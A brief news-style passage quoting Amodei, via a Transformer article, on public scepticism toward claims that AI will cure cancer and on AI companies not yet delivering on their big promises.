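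Amodei wrote in a post that most people now find talk of AI curing cancer "deceptive". He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven’t yet delivered on our big promises" (Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon*).
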